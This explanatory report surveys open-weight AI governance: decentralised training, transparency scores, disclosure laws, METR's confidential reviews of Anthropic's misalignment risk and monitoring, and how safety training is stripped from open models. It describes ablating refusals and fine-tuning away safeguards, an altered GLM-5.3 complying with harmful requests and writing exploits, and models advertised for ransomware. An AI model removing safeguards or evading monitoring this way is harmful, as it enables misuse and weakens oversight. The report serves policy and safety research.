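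Whoever is responsible for a run may not be able to end it. Covenant AI could have switched off its validator, and Cloudflare could have closed the storage accounts that carried all the updates. But every participant held a complete copy of the model and could have continued with another coordinator. In Pluralis's run, a single program called the Authorizer has to admit every new machine. If the company turned it off, no replacements could join and the run would probably shrink as machines left. Participants who each hold only one stage of the model would also have to cooperate to continue elsewhere. So splitting up the weights, which is bad for outside research, may make a run easier to stop.

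Several laws single out models by the amount of computing power used to train them. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, lists the main thresholds. The EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 applies to developers of models above 10²⁶. A common estimate of the total is

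operations ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

For Covenant-72B this gives 6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion, or about 4.8 × 10²³. That is a twentieth of the European threshold and less than a two-hundredth of the Californian one.

The formula gives the same total whether the chips are in one building or a hundred, so spreading out a run doesn't exempt it from a threshold. Each contributor knows only its own share, which may be tiny, so a coordinator has to be responsible for calculating the total. Rules might also need to specify whether rejected work counts, since Gauntlet left out about 30% of submitted updates. Rahman argues that regulators shouldn't rely on spotting large data centres, because a run across many small sites could go unnoticed. He recommends additional measures such as registering smaller clusters and tracking chips.

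### Covenant AI's break with Bittensor

A dispute in April 2026 showed how hard it can be to tell who controls a decentralised network. Covenant AI had coordinated its run through Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people in a cryptocurrency, TAO, for work on AI. Bittensor is divided into *subnets*, each with its own project, and the network's payments to them are called *emissions*.

On 9 April Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving Bittensor. Dare wrote that the network had attracted people by promising that no single entity controlled it, and that "that promise is a lie." According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), three people jointly approve upgrades to the network, but Dare alleged that Bittensor's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, controlled the group and made changes whenever he liked. Dare also accused Steeves of suspending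 Covenant AI's emissions, removing its power to moderate its own discussion channels, declaring its subnet infrastructure obsolete, and timing token sales to put pressure on the company.

Steeves replied the next day. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) quotes him: "I do not have the ability to suspend emissions." He said he had sold some of his holdings in Covenant AI's three subnets because they weren't running, and that the sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted temporarily stopping Dare from deleting posts that Steeves described as honest criticism, but said he had later restored the ability. He said he didn't understand the accusation about infrastructure, and he didn't respond to the claim that he controlled the three-person group.

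The public statements don't settle who was right, but the two accounts overlap. Steeves agreed he had sold tokens and that the sales had changed Covenant AI's emissions, though he said any holder's sales have the same effect. So even on his account, a large holder can reduce a project's income without any formal power over it. He also agreed that he had been able to restrict what Dare did in Covenant AI's own channel. Neither fact proves that he ran the network, but both are reasons not to take the word "decentralised" as a description of who has power.

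TAO fell by 15% within two hours of the announcement, from $338 to $285. Because Bittensor pays contributors in TAO, a quarrel between two people reduced the value of every contributor's pay. Covenant AI had already published the weights of Covenant-72B, so researchers who had downloaded them kept their copies. The company said it would continue decentralised training elsewhere.

### How far these runs are from the frontier

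At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised runs had used about a thousandth of the computing power behind leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B, which was still in training at the time, doesn't narrow this gap much. Based on Rahman's figures for other models, it used about a seventh as much computing power as DeepSeek-V3 and less than a hundredth as much as GPT-5.

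Epoch AI calculates that decentralised training runs grew about 20-fold a year in scale from 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier models. If both rates continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will, more because of the supply of chips than the speed of the internet. Methods like SparseLoCo could train much larger models, but the owners of a great many chips would have to agree to take part.

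Epoch AI uses two earlier networks to estimate how large a decentralised training network could become. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins, had enough computing power at its peak to train a model with about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, roughly the scale of GPT-4. The machines behind Bitcoin are worth about $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI chips could pay for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations. Epoch AI concludes that today's decentralised networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger but are unlikely to match frontier training runs this decade. The range is wide because the two examples differ so much. People joined Bitcoin to make money, so a training network would have to pay comparably well to attract as much hardware.

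Adding participants also makes training less efficient. In experiments that Epoch AI cites, going from one DiLoCo participant to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the computing power. If that trend held up to 10,000 participants, a run would need about six times as much computation as a centralized run to get the same result, though nobody has tested DiLoCo near that scale.

Kryś and colleagues point out that companies with their own data centres can also adopt any improvement in these methods. Those companies will usually have faster connections and better chips as well. Centrally trained models that companies release are likely to remain the better choice for researchers who want to study the most capable open models. Decentralised training would matter more if those companies stopped releasing weights, provided that the networks that replaced them released theirs.

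## Transparency scores, disclosure laws and private access for auditors

Companies train most of the models that researchers want to study. A model's weights leave out much of what a researcher needs to know, such as what was in the training data and how the company tested the model. The company can publish this information voluntarily or because a law requires it, or show it privately to an evaluator it has chosen.

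### How the Transparency Index works

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on how much they disclose about their leading models. Researchers at Stanford and other American universities have published three editions, in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest, which has 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model and its tests, and 36 concern how people use it and how the company deals with problems. The indicators include whether the company discloses the size of its training data and whether it publishes the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat its risk tests.

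The researchers asked 23 companies to report on themselves, and seven did. For six others, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the researchers compiled reports from public documents and used an AI agent to search for anything they had missed. Two people then independently scored each of these 13 companies on every indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion.

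Each company then had a week to respond to its scores. Companies clarified or corrected their answers on an average of about 19 indicators, which raised the average score by 9.7 points. A company's score therefore depends partly on how much effort it puts into its reply. The researchers published the final reports with the scores, so readers can see which disclosure earned each point.

A point in a transparency score shows that a company disclosed something, not that the disclosure is true. IBM, for example, estimated that one of its Granite models cost $10 million to build, including $4 million for processing data. Few companies reveal such costs, but an outsider would need IBM's accounts to check the estimate.

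### The fall in scores since 2024

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in December 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that Meta fell from 60 to 31 and the French company Mistral from 55 to 18.

The comparison doesn't fully support the headline, because the researchers changed the test. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, while 55 were new and 36 came from revising, splitting or merging older ones. Some indicators also became stricter. A company could once earn a point for any clear description of what its model could do, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have.

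The group of companies changed too. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores the four newcomers at 32 for DeepSeek, 26 for Alibaba and 14 each for xAI and Midjourney. Without them, the average would have been about 49, so adding them accounts for roughly half of the 17-point fall. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also dropped, from 74% to 30%.

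Some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and Google published its documentation for Gemini 2.5 late. These cases are better evidence of a decline than the change in the average.

No 2026 edition had appeared by early December 2026. Wan and colleagues published the 2025 edition in a journal in 2026, so some citations give that year, but the scores are the same.

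### Open weights without much information

The five companies whose flagship models have open weights averaged 50 points, and the eight with closed models averaged 35. Much of this gap is due to IBM; without it, the open-weight average falls to 39. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, whose models are far more widely used in research than IBM's, all scored in the bottom half of the Index.

The scores by topic, as percentages of the available points, show where the open-weight developers did better:

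| Company | Weights | Facts about the model | Facts about the training data | Risks | Safeguards in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Open | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | Open | 75% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Meta | Open | 75% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Alibaba | Open | 75% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Anthropic | Closed | 25% | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| OpenAI | Closed | 0% | 0% | 60% | 80% |

A developer that releases weights can hardly hide the model's size and design, because users need that information to run it. It can still withhold information about its training data and its own safety tests. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba each earned only one of the five points for facts about training data, which they got for disclosing the data's size. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed far more about risks than those three did, although outsiders cannot inspect their models' weights.

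None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. An outsider who suspects that one of them trained its model on a test of 200 dangerous requests could not check this from what the companies have published. Only IBM described its training data in enough detail for others to recreate it and gave auditors and other outsiders access to it. IBM was also the only company whose risk tests outsiders could repeat.

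The Index leaves out nonprofit and academic developers, so it has no scores for fully open models such as OLMo and Apertus. Researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands run the European Open Source AI Index, which includes these models. It rates individual models instead of companies, and marks each of 14 features, including training data, weights, code, documentation and licence, as open, partly open or closed. *Rethinking Open Source Generative AI* (Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, 2024) introduced much of this method and ranked BLOOMZ, from the volunteer project behind BLOOM, near the top and Meta's Llama models near the bottom.

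The European index is more useful for choosing a model to study, because it mostly covers things a researcher can download or read. The Stanford index is more useful for studying a company's conduct, such as whether it reports misuse or protects whistleblowers. A high rank on one is weak evidence of a high rank on the other, since a university could publish every file behind a model and still have no policy on reporting misuse.

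### What the law makes developers publish

Several laws now require some of these disclosures. They differ in what they make public and what they reserve for officials or auditors.

| Law | What the public gets | What officials or auditors get |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A summary of the training data | Technical documentation, on request |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days; summaries of the risks from models the company uses internally |
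| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A safety framework | Reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Disclosures similar to those in California and New York | Access for an annual independent audit, starting in 2028 |

The EU's AI Act is most useful for investigating training data. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of the training content for each new model. They have until August 2027 to do so for older models. In the European Commission's template, they have to name the large public datasets they used and list the web domains that supplied the most text, generally the top 10%. They also have to describe the data they licensed, took from users or generated with other models.

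An outsider could search the named public datasets for the 200 dangerous requests. A match would show that the developer had obtained the test, though the developer might have filtered it out before training. The list of domains is weaker evidence because it can show which websites the developer copied text from, but not which pages. An outsider probably couldn't detect the test in licensed or synthetic data.

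The Act partly exempts open-source models. Their developers don't have to prepare technical documentation for officials or for companies that build on the model if the licence lets people use, change and share it, and the weights and details of its design are public. They still have to publish the training summary and have a policy for complying with copyright law. The reason given in the preamble is that open weights don't necessarily reveal much about the training data, as the Stanford researchers also found. The exemption doesn't apply to models the EU classes as a systemic risk, which normally include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

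The American state laws are about catastrophic risk and don't require developers to describe their training data. Under SB 53, a large developer has to explain in its framework how it assesses and limits such risks. In its report on a new model, it has to summarise the risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. Researchers can compare these promises with what the company does later, and in some cases repeat a test on the released model. But the law doesn't require companies to publish the test questions, the model's answers or the weights, so a summary may contain nothing that an outsider can check. Companies may also remove details to protect trade secrets or security. They have to describe what they removed and why, as far as that protection allows, and keep the full version for five years.

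New York's law is similar but gives developers less time to report incidents. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the state has already opened registration for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million.

Illinois's law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). An auditor with inside access could check claims that public documents can't settle. Other researchers will see only what the auditors' findings make public, and nobody will know how much that is until the first audits in 2028.

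### Showing the evidence to a chosen evaluator

Some companies already voluntarily let outside evaluators read confidential material. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. In October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by pursuing goals their developers did not intend.

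The METR reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, which included examples the company had withheld from the public version. They did not inspect the models or the company's systems. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers said its comments did not change their conclusions.

Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. The withheld examples also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

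A researcher with only the public report could not have learned this about the monitoring and still can't check it. The review is therefore evidence that private access can uncover weaknesses that a company's publications don't show. But other researchers have to rely on METR's judgment of how serious the examples were.

Anthropic soon expanded METR's access. On 15 October it announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team has, along with company computers and desks, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic also gave up any veto over publication of METR's risk analysis.

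The first results came out on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers speed up. That is plausible, and a safety advocate might agree, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead. Outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material was dangerous to publish rather than just commercially valuable.

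METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can see how much of the argument is missing.

Anthropic's public wording shows why auditors need to read the private report. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that the company's public report in August acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. The private report gave a central estimate just below two, with the true figure plausibly higher but more likely lower. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was accurate, but it misled readers about how far below two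 the estimate was.

Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold.

### Can a chosen evaluator be independent?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with comparable personal ties to a client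 might have to decline the audit.

METR's record is some evidence that these ties haven't silenced it. In May 2026, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's October and November reviews were also critical. But Gyges is right about METR's lack of authority. Unlike a bank supervisor, it has no legal powers and can only publish its findings, and Anthropic can end the arrangement. The Illinois law may partly fix this by making audits compulsory, depending on who chooses and pays the auditors.

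A second problem is that readers can't judge an evaluator whose evidence they can't see. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that outside investigators should publish their verdicts along with as much of their evidence as possible. Readers would still have to trust that an investigator wasn't lying, but they could form their own view of what the evidence meant. Other companies could copy methods that worked, and scientists could tell careful evaluators from overly friendly ones. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face, thinks that report came close to this standard, although METR didn't publish its prompts or code.

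The November assessment falls well short of that standard, since most of its best evidence is missing. But confidential access doesn't always require such heavy redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR states that the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it.

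With private access, an evaluator could search a closed model's fine-tuning data for the 200 dangerous requests and report whether it contains them, without revealing the data. If the company also published a hash of the files, a second evaluator could later confirm that both had searched the same files. Neither evaluator would know whether the company had handed over all of its data, a problem auditors of fully open models also face.

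### Protecting people who test without an invitation

Most outside researchers will never receive confidential access. They can test a closed model through an ordinary account, but this may break the company's rules. A researcher who sends a chatbot 200 new dangerous requests looks much like a person who wants the answers, and the company could suspend the account or threaten to sue.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that companies make two promises to good-faith safety researchers. A *legal safe harbour* would commit companies not to sue researchers who follow agreed rules for reporting the faults they find. A *technical safe harbour* would protect those researchers' accounts from suspension. To keep criminals from claiming these protections, companies could let universities or other independent bodies vet researchers, or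 offer a fair appeal to anyone they suspend.

The proposal is still mostly voluntary. In 2024, the US Copyright Office declined a related request to exempt such research from the law against bypassing digital locks, partly because the researchers' main obstacle was the companies' terms of service, which an exemption would not change. SB 53's protections for reporting dangers cover employees but not outside testers.

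The 2025 Transparency Index added an indicator for whether a company discloses its policy on legal action against good-faith testers. It is one of seven indicators about monitoring models after release. IBM earned all seven points, so it has published such a policy, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI earned none. Wan and colleagues award the point for disclosure, so a researcher can't infer from it alone how much protection a policy gives.

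The missing protection matters less for Alibaba and DeepSeek, because researchers can download their models and test them without an account. The flagship xAI and Midjourney models in the Index were closed, and neither company has published an assurance for researchers who test without permission.

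## Removed safeguards and the rules for releasing models

Anyone who downloads a model can test it or misuse it without the developer's permission. They can remove its safeguards, share the altered copy and keep using it whatever the developer later decides. Companies and governments disagree about how far these risks should restrict the release of weights, and most of the restrictions they have considered would also affect research.

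### What developers give up when they publish weights

Companies train closed models to refuse dangerous requests, filter the questions and answers, watch for misuse, and close the accounts of people who break the rules. Of these protections, only the training is built into the weights. A developer can publish a filter with an open-weight model, but people who run the model on their own machines can leave the filter off.

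They can also undo the safety training. In their 2026 survey of open-weight risks, Casper and colleagues found that even safety training designed to withstand tampering lasts only several hundred steps of fine-tuning when independent testers try to reverse it, though its developers often report much better results. Fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can also undo safety training, so a company that adapts a model to answer customers' questions may accidentally weaken its refusals.

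A refusal score therefore describes an open-weight model only as its developer released it. A model that refuses 196 of 200 dangerous requests at release may refuse none once someone removes its safeguards. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Anthropic removed the safety restrictions from Z.ai's GLM-5.3, after which it complied with every harmful request in one set of tests. In other tests, GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts.

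A developer that learns of such problems after releasing a model's weights can't take the model back. OpenAI could withdraw its faulty GPT-4o update because the model ran on its own servers. But its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b was getting over 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote, and OpenAI has no way to delete those copies.

Repairing a released model is also difficult. Programmers can usually fix a fault in ordinary software by changing a few lines of code and sending out an automatic update. Zingg and colleagues point out that quick repairs to a language model, such as further fine-tuning, sometimes only hide the fault. Developers can be sure of removing it only by retraining the model from scratch. Even then, they have no established way to send the new version to everyone who has the old one. Some people run the model offline, and others have fine-tuned it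 and would lose their changes if they switched to the new version.

Zingg and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning could raise a model's abilities only within limits set by its original training. Developers can therefore estimate the worst that tampering could do by altering the model themselves and testing it, but they have to do this before release.

### Does openness favour attackers?

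Zingg and colleagues accept that open weights help both attackers and defenders. Researchers learned much of what they know about attacks on language models by studying open ones, and developers have used that knowledge to protect closed models. In 2024 Andrew Arditi and colleagues found that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused a request. The finding helped explain refusals, but it also helped people remove them. Arditi told Stokel-Walker, "I honestly feel a bit torn."

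Zingg and colleagues think attackers gain more overall, partly because models are so hard to repair and partly because of who gets hurt. A flaw in ordinary software mostly endangers the people who run it, so they have a reason to install the fix, and each person who does leaves attackers with one fewer target. But a model that will help someone make a weapon endangers other people. Someone who wants the weapon will keep the old version, no matter how many careful users switch to a safer one.

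They add that finding a model's flaws depends mainly on computing power, which attackers may have more incentive to use. Attacks developed on an open model sometimes also work on other models, even unrelated ones, so publishing one set of weights could make closed models less safe too.

Technology companies made the opposing case in an open letter in July 2026. According to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), they argued that attackers increasingly use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect and simulate attacks. They also argued that more people can find and fix faults in open models. Hugging Face's response to the July 2026 intrusion supports the first point. Fortune (2026) reported that the company turned to a Chinese open model after the guardrails on American models hindered its defence.

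Zingg and colleagues are right only if open weights give attackers something they can't easily get from a closed service. The researchers concede that attackers who can only send prompts already succeed in many cases. If every closed model were that easy to fool, keeping weights private would protect nobody. Anthropic found that simple techniques often defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards but never Claude's, which suggests that open weights do give attackers an advantage.

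The signatories must instead assume that defenders can fix what they find, which is plausible for computer security. A defender who uses an open model to find a hole in a browser can repair the browser, which protects its users even though the model stays the same. Nobody can issue a similar patch against a pathogen. The case for openness is therefore much stronger for computer security than for biology, though even in computer security it depends on defenders acting before attackers do.

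### What Hugging Face removes and what stays

In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having their safeguards removed, according to Stokel-Walker. That is about 0.2% of the 3 million models on the site. The count relies on uploaders' tags, so it misses altered models without such tags, and it may include several copies of the same model.

Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model without safeguards doesn't necessarily fit that description. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing safeguards, calls them "censorship" and says that removing them just turns a model into "an answering machine".

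In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had marketed for offensive hacking. Another version from the same uploader, also without safeguards, stayed up. Users have to accept conditions to download it, and the uploader claims that the model refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. Stokel-Walker found other models on the site that their uploaders advertised for attacks, including one whose creators said they had tested it by having it generate working ransomware. Hugging Face didn't answer questions about why it had removed one such model and left others.

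Under the policy, an altered model with a neutral description is a borderline case, but one whose creators advertise the ransomware it produces is a clear violation. Descriptions are weak evidence, though, because uploaders can rewrite them without changing the model. Testing the models themselves would give better evidence, but Casper and colleagues observe that nobody has the infrastructure to do this at such a scale.

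A stricter policy could also hurt research. Studies of emergent misalignment depend on models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave, and a ban on every model with weakened safeguards would cover those too. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, acknowledges that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but distinguishes this from offering altered models to everyone. One compromise would be to make users request access to such models and have someone other than the uploader approve the requests. This would make casual misuse harder while still letting researchers get the models.

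### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) develops what is probably the most promising defence for open-weight models so far. The team removed text related to biological weapons from the training data, so that the model would have no such knowledge to unlock, then tested whether other people could put the knowledge back.

The researchers first had a language model list key terms from 24,453 relevant documents, then searched the training data for documents with at least two of those terms. About 92% of the pretraining documents had fewer than two and were kept. The strictest version of the filter discarded the rest. A milder version, used only in the last phase of training, sent them to a small classifier that kept the harmless ones. This version discarded 5% of the documents from that phase, compared with 9.4% for the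 strict version. Filtering with the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, including one on unfiltered text for comparison. They tested the models' knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. A model can score 46% on these questions by always picking the longest of the four answers, compared with 25% by guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second test in which the model rates each answer separately, so it can't compare them.

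On the second test, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their scores on unrelated subjects didn't suffer. They still scored poorly after the researchers fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of biology text the filter had removed. They withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected by the best methods that developers apply after training. One of those methods, *circuit breaking*, trains a finished model to disrupt its own internal calculations when a dangerous subject comes up.

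| What the researchers did to the model | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned it on weapons-related biology | Held up for 10,000 steps | Failed far sooner |
| Fine-tuned it on ordinary encyclopedia text | Held up | Failed quickly |
| Gave it a passage containing the answer | Failed | Held up |
| Fine-tuned it on the biology and gave it the passage | Failed | Failed |

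The filter's main weakness is that a model can still use information supplied in its prompt. When the researchers gave filtered models a summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer, the models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences held when a model was both fine-tuned and given a passage. O'Brien and colleagues point out that people who can find the right passage could read it themselves, so the model may add little. That argument is reasonable when one summary contains the whole answer, but less reassuring when a task requires combining many papers.

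Filtering also doesn't seem to work for every kind of harm. Other researchers have found that models trained without toxic text are sometimes easier to trick than models trained with it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can remove precise facts, which appear in relatively few documents, but not general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes. Casper and colleagues list hacking as an open question, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Filtering, the best available defence, may therefore do little about the altered models that uploaders advertise for cyberattacks.

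Researchers would also have to test a filtered model differently. It might agree to all 200 dangerous requests but give useless answers to those about biology, and a test that counts refusals would still rate it as very dangerous. Checking whether the answers are correct would be more informative, but it takes expert knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 training steps isn't a lot, since someone who can run 100 could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training text to be the bigger obstacle for an attacker, because the questions and documents they used cost more than $200,000 to produce. But they didn't measure how much text an attacker would need. They also tried adding false biology to the training data, which did not help and often raised the models' scores.

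It is unclear how well the results apply to the leading open models. The models in the experiments were small, weaker than other open models of their size, and not trained to hold conversations. A larger model might work out more of the missing knowledge from what remains. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, and note that developers publish too little about their filters for precise comparisons.

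O'Brien and colleagues published their models, so others can compare a model that never learned a subject with one that did. The comparison could help explain why safety training that developers add later is so easy to undo. Zingg and colleagues warn that publishing details of a filter is risky, because attackers who know how it works may be able to write poisoned documents that get past it.

### Sixteen open problems

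Casper and colleagues list 16 technical problems that researchers would have to solve to manage the risks of open weights properly. They fall into five areas:

| Area | What researchers still need to work out |
|---|---|
| Training data | Which harms filtering prevents; how to filter many languages, images and very large datasets; when dangerous abilities arise from harmless text |
| Training methods | How to make a model forget something for good; how to give it false beliefs about dangerous procedures without side effects; how to stop it using dangerous information that it looks up |
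| Tests of altered models | Which benchmarks to use; which alterations to assume in the worst case; how to find the most effective attacks and defences; how to test thousands of models |
| Staged release | How to stop users reconstructing the parts of a model that a developer withholds; how to make partial release cheaper; whether special hardware or encryption is practical |
| Tracing models | How to mark a model so that the mark survives changes; how to identify its parents from its weights; how to prove how its developer trained it |

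Better ways to trace a model's origins would help fill in the parent fields that uploaders leave blank on Hugging Face. Researchers can already reconstruct some family relationships by comparing models' weights. But charting the whole site this way would take millions of comparisons, and current methods can't handle merged models.

Developers report little work on most of these problems. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten widely downloaded language models released in 2025. The documentation for six models mentioned selecting training data for safety, and only that for gpt-oss included tests of deliberately altered versions. None of it mentioned training to resist tampering, staged release or methods for tracing copies. Developers may have done more than they reported, but outsiders can't assume so. Outsiders can test altered versions themselves because they have the weights,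 but only after the release, when it is too late to stop it.

### Releasing a model in stages

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, so a developer might first offer the model as a service to a small group, then to the public, and publish the weights only if nothing alarming happens. Casper and colleagues recommend this because the developer can watch how people use the model and improve its safeguards while it still controls every copy.

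A developer can also release only part of the model. In a *split* deployment, users run some of the layers on their own machines and the developer runs the rest, so the developer can still monitor the model or withdraw it. The two sides must exchange data for every token, which slows the model down, and attackers can easily reconstruct the missing part if it is small. Researchers could examine the layers they had, but they couldn't keep a complete copy to return to later.

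A gated download gives approved researchers the full weights, so they can do everything they could with a public model, but any of them could leak a copy. Delaying public release still helps safety research if the first people admitted include independent testers who try to remove the safeguards, because their findings can influence the decision to publish. Testers who find the same problems after a public release can only warn people about them.

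### The industry letter and the White House framework

Developers in the United States still largely decide for themselves whether to publish weights, and in July 2026 many companies campaigned to keep it that way. Their letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, had 25 signatories at first, including Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face. James (2026), in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, noted that none of them sold access to a closed frontier model. By 2 August the letter had 235 signatories, including OpenAI, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*.

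The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they opposed a ban. Anthropic was the most prominent sceptic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, holds that more capable open models become harder to control because developers can't revoke or update them, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Nvidia replied that closed models can also be misused, which is true but doesn't answer Amodei's point about what a developer can do after the misuse begins.

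The security company CrowdStrike was among the first to sign. In November its chief executive, George Kurtz, told Stokel-Walker that models without safeguards were "certainly problematic". Someone can consistently support open weights and object to altered versions, but nobody has yet found a way to allow open weights while preventing altered versions.

In August 2026 the White House introduced a framework for testing advanced models, but it reportedly left out American open-weight models. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but that this doesn't justify exempting them from risk requirements. The argument is convincing because testing before release matters more when a developer can't correct its mistakes afterwards.

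If open models are exempt from compulsory testing, researchers get new weights without delay but without official test results. Compulsory testing could slow releases and might lead some developers not to publish at all. But if officials tested altered versions and published their methods, outsiders could repeat the tests on the same weights, which they can't do with a closed model.

### Export controls

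The US government can restrict a closed model very quickly. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to make Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 available to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The restriction was temporary, but while it lasted, no researcher, American or not, could use the models through Anthropic's service.

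Such an order can't affect copies of weights that people have already downloaded. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only if governments apply them at the right points. Requiring a licence before publication would be effective but would amount to a ban on publishing, since people in almost any country can download a public file. Outside researchers could then use newer American models only through the developers' services, and would have to do white-box work on older or foreign models.

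Earlier American policies mostly left open models alone. An article in Just Security predicts that export controls on them would be porous and would disrupt innovation, and proposes that developers release each model in a way that matches its risk. A second article in Just Security warns that shutting down American open-weight development would drive users to Chinese models. It points out that most universities will never be able to build a frontier model and will work with whatever open models exist.

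### Proposals on Chinese models

James reported in July that American officials were also considering a ban on Chinese models, which they allege were made by copying American ones. A ban could disrupt outside research more than controls on American models would. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, is Chinese, and researchers have used Alibaba's Qwen models in many experiments on emergent misalignment. If a ban covered downloads, researchers in the United States might be unable to repeat those experiments legally, and American platforms might have to remove the models.

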